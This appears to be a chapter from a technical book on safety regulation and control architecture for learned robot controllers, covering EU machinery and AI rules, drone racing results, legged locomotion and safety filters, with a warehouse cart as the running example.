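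Two newer documents deal with learned software directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The warehouse cart with a learned planner and a laser scanner is an example of the second case. As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could claim to meet.

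The successor, TS 22440, is meant to supply them. ISO/IEC registered its first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance, and ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* again includes AI within a safety-related function in its scope. BSI says the series also has specific details on machine learning. The third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer can use a draft to prepare, but an assessor can't certify a learned safety function against text that may still change.

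### Frozen networks in aviation

Established aviation rules, much like IEC 61508, grade software by how bad a failure would be and prescribe stricter processes for higher grades, without giving the code a failure rate. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers systems that assist a person or work with one. It excludes models that keep learning in service, so the network must be frozen when the manufacturer applies for approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

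Freezing a network makes it a fixed function, but EASA does not treat that as sufficient. The applicant must also describe the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover them, estimate how well the model will perform on new data, and test whether small changes in the input disrupt its output. EASA proposed more formal guidance on these requirements in November 2025. The proposal still did not cover learned systems that act without human supervision, such as the safety function that the warehouse cart would need.

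Under the EU's 2026 changes to its AI rules, described below, the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI used as a safety component.

### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving behaviour

In the EU, a warehouse cart counts as a machine. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but according to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess six categories. Two of these cover "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", either in a separate safety component or built into the machine.

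The law permits learned safety functions but does not let the manufacturer approve them alone. It also sets conditions for the control systems of machines with learned behaviour and varying degrees of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. These rules do not require a system to produce identical outputs from identical inputs.

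It is unclear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. In ordinary English it does not, because it has stopped changing. But the certification company Intertek suggests in *Self Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if its developers trained it to respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, the cart's person detector would need an outside assessment even if it were functionally deterministic. Intertek sells such assessments, and its reading is not official. The Commission's guide to the regulation might settle the point, but IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machine safety, reports that only draft chapters have appeared.

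Manufacturers disliked this uncertainty. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four trade associations asked to delay the rules on machine learning by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025, arguing that assessment by an outside body is crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. The associations dropped the request for a delay from their next paper, published in March 2026, without giving a reason.

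### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The cart's detector would also have come under the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk AI in products were due to apply from August 2027. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and stopped the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents (Council of the European Union, 2026).

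That leaves about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies but may not yet contain these requirements. Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani, two officials of the trade union confederation, call this period a limbo. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise him, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

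The gap is narrower than this suggests. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full. So does the outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions, from January 2027. If the forklift's braking system falls under the conditions above, its manufacturer must also arrange for the missing record. The more detailed duties, such as quality criteria for training data, are absent for now. In the meantime, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act also gains a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation. However, those standards were late, which was one reason for postponing the AI Act's own duties. Ståhl and Romani add that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

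Changing the model after sale can also have legal consequences. According to a notice for a German training course, Mittelstand Cafe's *Neue Maschinenverordnung*, anyone who substantially modifies a machine already in use may legally become its manufacturer. This could happen to a warehouse that retrained the cart's person detector on its own recordings, if the change created new dangers that required further protective measures.

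The Omnibus also clarified which AI counts as a safety component. AI that only improves performance or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. If a cart's laser scanner stops it for anyone in its path, whatever the learned planner does, the manufacturer can argue that the planner is not a safety component because its failure endangers nobody. But if the same cart relies on a learned detector to notice a worker leaning out above the scanner's beam, the detector is a safety component. A separate safety layer can therefore save a manufacturer a lot of work on the learned part, but only for the dangers the layer covers.

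## The case for learned control down to the motors

The fourth premise was that real robots separate deciding from executing and lose little speed or skill by doing so. Some roboticists reject this premise and let a learned controller run the whole machine, including the motors. They can cite races that such controllers have won. They also argue that the newest robots have no separate decision to supervise, and that a hand-written layer can itself cause accidents.

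### Trial and error in a simulator

A learned flight controller starts as a network of random numbers in a simulated drone, which crashes almost at once. The developers score every attempt, and the score does most of the teaching. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, trained a drone to fly through a series of gates with the reward

$$r_k=\|g-p_{k-1}\|-\|g-p_k\|-0.01\,\|\omega_k\|$$

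where $p_k$ is the drone's position at step $k$, $g$ the centre of the next gate and $\omega_k$ the drone's rotation rate. A drone that gets 20 centimetres closer to the gate while turning at 5 radians a second earns $0.2-0.05=0.15$ points. A collision costs 10 points, and finishing earns 10.

During training, a reinforcement learning program draws each command at random from a range that the network sets, then adjusts the network so that commands with better results than expected become more likely. Song and colleagues needed about ten minutes of training on one workstation. After training, the network is frozen, and the robot can always use the average command, which makes the network a fixed function.

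The random variation of simulated physics mentioned earlier is called domain randomisation. One simulated drone may have 30% more drag than the design figure and the next one weaker motors. The network receives no information about which version it is flying, so it has to find commands that work for all of them. Choosing the ranges takes judgement, and *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) calls the procedure "entirely ad hoc and task dependent".

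Walking robots learn the same way. *CTBC* (2025) traces the approach to a 2019 policy that took a desired velocity as input and output a target position for each joint. A later policy enabled the two-legged robot Cassie to climb real stairs without cameras.

### Learning against optimal control

The established alternative is optimal control, which calculates commands from equations of the machine's motion. Song and colleagues compared their policy with two versions of it on one race track. *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest possible flight beforehand, which takes hours, and then follows it. *Contouring control* follows a path without a fixed timetable and tries to move along it as fast as possible. The researchers tested all three methods from 50 random starting positions in a simple simulator and in a more realistic one, and then on a physical drone. The table gives the share of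 successful flights and the average lap time.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Physical drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps in the simple simulator, which used the same basic equations as its plan but added a delay and varied the thrust and drag. Even there it completed fewer than half of its flights, and it completed none in the other two tests. The fastest flight uses all the motors' thrust, so a drone that falls behind has no spare thrust to catch up. At 20 metres a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds puts it a metre from its planned position. The tracking program then steers towards a point further along the planned path, which may already be past the edge of a gate.

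The learned policy's advantage came from dropping the planned trajectory, which the conventional design uses to connect planning with control, and not from reinforcement learning being better at finding good commands. Song and colleagues tested this by giving the learned policy the same goal as the tracking program, which was to stay close to the planned flight. It followed the plan less closely than optimal control did, and it too failed in the realistic simulator. A policy trained to make progress through the gates passed them all there, even without domain randomisation.

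This is the best evidence against the fourth premise because it measures how much performance one particular split loses. However, the loss is smaller than the table suggests. In earlier work, engineers had made trajectory tracking succeed on every flight by planning with less thrust, which gave laps of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control had averaged 5.8 seconds after similar compromises. The learned policy took 5.35 seconds, 13% less than trajectory tracking and 8% less than contouring control. It also crashed or missed a gate in 15% of its physical flights. It completed all 15 laps on a more powerful drone, but if the laps were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 18% per lap.

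The learned policy did not control the motors directly either. It set the total thrust and the rotation rates, and a conventional controller running at a higher frequency turned these into motor commands. So the experiment is evidence against a hand-written layer that plans the path, but not against one that only carries out fast, simple commands.

### The Abu Dhabi race

A team from TU Delft, a Dutch university, removed that last conventional controller too. In April 2025 its drone won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. It could change a motor's command from zero to full throttle in 2 milliseconds, though the motor took longer to respond.

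Conditions in Abu Dhabi were harder than in the laboratory. Song's drone got its position from 36 cameras around the room, whereas the drones in Abu Dhabi could use only one camera and the motion sensors on board. The organisers also supplied the drones and laid out the track. The Delft drone's best time for two laps of 11 gates was 16.56 seconds, and it reached 28 metres a second, about 100 kilometres an hour. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival entry with separate planning and control modules, which reached 43 kilometres an hour in the same time trial. The two teams' software differed in many other ways, so the difference in speed doesn't measure the benefit of direct motor control.

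The controller has only three layers of 64 neurons, fewer in total than the aircraft networks that verification tools now handle routinely, so it is small enough to verify. Its 500 updates a second and the turbulent air around the propellers might still prevent a proof.

Only the control was learned end to end. One network picked out the gates in the camera image, but the state estimate came from a Kalman filter, the standard form of the predict-and-correct method described earlier. The controller that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights, and errors in this estimate caused its crashes. In tight turns the accelerometer reached its limit of 16 g and gave false readings, so the estimated position drifted away from the true one. The team fixed this with conventional engineering, by making the filter use the value from a model of the drone when the accelerometer reading differed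 too much from it. The drone completed two of four flights before the change and all three after it.

The team's most reliable controller completed 38 of 43 flights. At about 23 seconds per flight, its five failures occurred in 16 minutes of flying, a rate of roughly 18 an hour. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of them to hardware or to work in progress, and a racing team accepts crashes in exchange for speed. But the standard for the warehouse cart allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a fast lap is not evidence that a controller meets that limit. Simulation predicted the lap times well but the crashes poorly, because it left out the errors in the camera-based position estimate.

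The organisers recorded no finishing time for any of the three human champions in the knockout heats, and in the final they recorded none for the drone either. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone because its software could not detect other drones. A warehouse cart that could not detect people would have the same weakness, however good its motor controller.

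Learned control has done well in other fast machines. *Race to Recovery* (2026) concludes that learned control has overtaken model-based control for driving cars at the limit of their grip, citing superhuman lap times in the racing simulator Gran Turismo.

### Walking without a timetable for the feet

A conventional walking controller has to decide when each foot touches the ground. With four feet and ten time steps, there are $2^{40}$ possible schedules, about a trillion. Engineers usually avoid searching through them by designing the gait by hand and treating the body as a single rigid block. According to *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), this gives robust walking on flat ground, but hand-designed gaits don't extend to complicated situations, and the designs that handle rough terrain depend on accurate position estimates, which are hard to get outdoors. A learned policy outputs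 joint targets, and the footsteps follow from them, so it doesn't need a schedule.

The split between learned and deterministic control can also take a different form. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control, which replans at every step, as a predictive safety filter does. The combined controller ran on legged and wheeled-legged robots weighing 50 to 120 kilograms, which stepped irregularly as the situation required. It transferred from simulation to the real robots without domain randomisation. The tests were on flat ground, though, and learned walking has its clearest advantage on rough ground.

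### Robots with no visible decision

The cart's decision component outputs steps such as "wait" or "take another aisle", which a program can check before anything moves. A vision-language-action model would output wheel speeds instead. If the cart slowed down as the worker stepped out, nobody could identify the part of the calculation where it decided to let her pass. On this view, engineers can't apply the claim to such a model, because it has no boundary between decisions and motor control to supervise.

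Helix 02, Figure's humanoid system, takes learned control furthest. In the company's video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions and no human help. With its hands full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. These movements would be difficult for a design that walks, stops and then reaches. Figure says it trained System 0, the learned controller that replaced its hand-written code, on over 1,000 hours of human movement and in more than 200,000 parallel simulations.

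All of this comes from Figure. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would perform in a different kitchen.

Even so, the system Figure describes has two boundaries between networks. At the first, a slow reasoning network passes a list of numbers to a faster one, System 1, and a program can't easily read a decision from that list. At the second, System 1 sends System 0 a target for every joint, 200 times a second. Software could read those targets, predict where the arms will go and limit their movement. System 0 receives joint positions and the body's motion but no camera images, so it cannot steer around a person on its own. Figure has replaced the hand-written code on one side of this second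 boundary with a network, but the system still separates deciding on a movement from executing it.

A single network that controlled the whole robot would still send numerical commands to the motors, and a filter can always be placed between the two. Its usefulness depends on how well it can predict the robot's motion from those commands. It can use a wheel speed to predict where a cart will be in a tenth of a second, but it can predict very little from the torque in a humanoid's ankle unless it also has a model of the whole body.

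Most learned walking policies leave more than that to conventional software. They output a target angle $q^*$ for each joint, and a fixed loop turns it into a torque,

$$u=K_P\,(q^*-q)-K_D\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the present angle and $\dot q$ its rate of change. The drive then cuts $u$ to a maximum. With $K_P=100$ newton metres per radian, a joint at rest that is 0.4 radians off target would get 40 newton metres, or 30 if that is the limit. However wild the target, the torque stays within bounds. This protects the gears and limits how hard an arm can push. It does not stop the robot from walking into someone. A 60-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has 68 joules of kinetic energy, whatever the torque limit in its knees.

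### When the protective layer makes things worse

Suppose that someone bumps into a humanoid and sets its body moving at speed $v$. In the simple model used earlier, with the weight 0.9 metres above the feet, a fall develops on a time scale of $T=0.3$ seconds. To come to rest, the robot must put a foot down at a point that is $vT$ ahead at first and moves away as the fall develops. A foot moving at speed $u$ reaches it at time $t$ if

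$$ut\ge vT\,e^{t/T}$$

The required foot speed is lowest at $t=T$, where $u\ge 2.7v$. After a bump of 0.5 metres a second, the foot has to move at about 1.4 metres a second or more. To protect people, a safety filter might reasonably limit every part of the robot to 1 metre a second near them. The robot then can't catch itself with a single step, and it may fall on someone.

A filter with a complete model of the robot's balance could allow the step, but such models are hard to build, so engineers use simpler ones. The same problem is mild on the cart, because braking is nearly always the right reaction and a filter rarely blocks it.

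Filters can also leave a robot stuck, even without a collision. Suppose the packing station is directly behind a pillar and the model keeps steering the cart straight ahead. The filter slows the cart until it stops half a metre from the pillar, where it stays. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. They warn that a filter can also make a robot circle endlessly or drift away without limit, even if the original controller was stable. They tune the controller and the filter together to prevent this. In numerical experiments on obstacle avoidance, this removed the resting points while keeping the robot within its safe set. The method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it doesn't yet apply to a large network.

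A filter can also push the robot into situations that the network's training never included. Hu and colleagues saw this when their filter lifted the arm unusually high and it then behaved erratically. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that a small drone's policy, trained without the filter, tracked its path poorly once the filter was active. Such a policy can also cause *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly commands the machine past a limit, the filter stops it each time, and the machine jerks back and forth.

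### Training with the filter in place

The obvious answer is to let the policy practise with the filter it will have in use. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to the training. The filter corrects every command before the simulated drone carries it out. Each attempt starts from a state that the filter can keep safe. The policy also loses points for each correction, in proportion to

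$$\|u_{\text{policy}}-u_{\text{filter}}\|^2$$

If the cart's model proposed 1.4 metres a second and the filter allowed 1.0, the penalty would be 0.16 times a chosen weight. This penalty teaches the policy to stay within the limits before the filter has to act. In simulation and on the physical drone, these changes improved performance and reduced chattering. The policy also needed fewer attempts to learn, because it wasted none on flights bound to crash.

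*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) goes further and claims to prove that a filtered policy can eventually perform as well as the best policy that obeys the safety constraint. If engineers set the constraint so tightly that it rules out the humanoid's fast step, that best policy will lack the step too.

Training this way takes a lot of computation, because a predictive filter solves an optimisation problem at every step and training takes millions of steps. The policy may also come to rely on the filter and perform badly without it. That is harmless if the filter is always there, but a policy trained with a margin of 0.5 metres may need retraining if engineers later change the margin to 0.7 metres. The proof about the filter still holds, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the policy.

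*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety filter only during training. The filter is simple enough to solve with a formula, which keeps training fast, and an added reward encourages commands that respect the safety margin. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs with no filter running. The researchers prefer this approach for humanoids because running a filter on the robot would require computing time and an accurate state estimate, both of which are scarce on humanoids.

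The theorem shows that the filter's guarantee holds, up to a small error, when the simulator advances in short steps. It doesn't cover the policy once the filter is removed. After that, the evidence that the robot is safe comes only from tests, as it does for any other large network. Giving up the guarantee for better performance may be sensible for a robot that might stumble on a stair. But the worker in the aisle would lose a proven stop and get a learned one, without a gain in the cart's speed or skill that could justify the change.

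### Data against engineering

In May 2025, the robotics conference ICRA ended with a debate on whether data will solve robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later published the debate as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, moderated it. He set out his own view in an editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025).

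He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest set of recorded robot movements comes to about one year. Simulation makes up for the missing data for robots that fly or walk, but not for robots that handle objects, because an error of less than a millimetre in a simulated contact can determine whether a real gripper holds a glass or drops it. This is consistent with learned control having had its clearest successes with drones and legged robots.

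Goldberg advises combining learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which builds a robot from separate modules that people can understand, test and replace one at a time. Robots built this way are reliable enough to sell, and their daily work produces the missing data. Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data in four years. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, which a sorting centre can tolerate.

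MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data at the debate. Rus said that physical models work in controlled environments and collapse outside them. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. With more demonstrations, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended models. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," said Kaelbling, who considered this unacceptable where safety is critical. Animesh Garg favoured a mixture. In the blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a former supporter of modular methods now expects data to win eventually, but still expects systems to have modules, which developers will train together and divide according to the data they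 have.

Goldberg agrees with the other side that learning will eventually overtake engineering, and disputes only when. His figure of 100,000 years holds only if robots keep collecting data at the present rate. If the amount collected doubled every year, the data gap would close in about 17 years.

Neither side was arguing about determinism. Goldberg's list of old-fashioned methods includes RANSAC, which discards bad measurements by repeatedly drawing random samples. He values engineered modules because people can inspect and repair them. The Delft team's accelerometer fix is an example. The team could find the fault because the state estimate was a separate module with a meaning they understood.

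### Where the split costs little and where it costs much

A slow machine that can safely stand still loses little working time to a hand-written layer that only limits its commands. Suppose a cart slows from 1.5 to 0.5 metres a second for 3 metres whenever it meets a worker, which adds 4 seconds. With 1,000 encounters a day across a fleet of 20 carts that each run 20 hours, the fleet loses about 67 minutes a day, or 0.3% of its working time. Learned control of the wheels would win back almost none of this, because the cart slows to protect the worker and its motors already follow their commands well. A parcel-sorting arm behind a fence is a similar case.

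Deterministic control reduces performance more when a machine needs the full output of its motors. A racing drone flies at full throttle, so a filter that holds 10% of the thrust in reserve makes it about 5% slower through a bend. Song and colleagues' comparison suggests that the drone loses a further 8 to 13% if a hand-written planner also sets its path. A delivery drone could easily tolerate both losses. A legged robot with a fixed, hand-designed gait may not be able to cross rough ground at all, but it could keep its torque limits with very little loss of performance.

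Humanoids that carry things among people are the hardest case. They must coordinate their arms and legs, they can't simply switch off, and they are heavy enough to hurt someone. A filter with a simple model may also classify the movement that saves them from falling as dangerous. If a humanoid, rather than the cart, carried the bin past the worker, its makers could train it with the filter in place and permit fast steps away from her. They would have to keep her out of its reach until they had shown that this worked.
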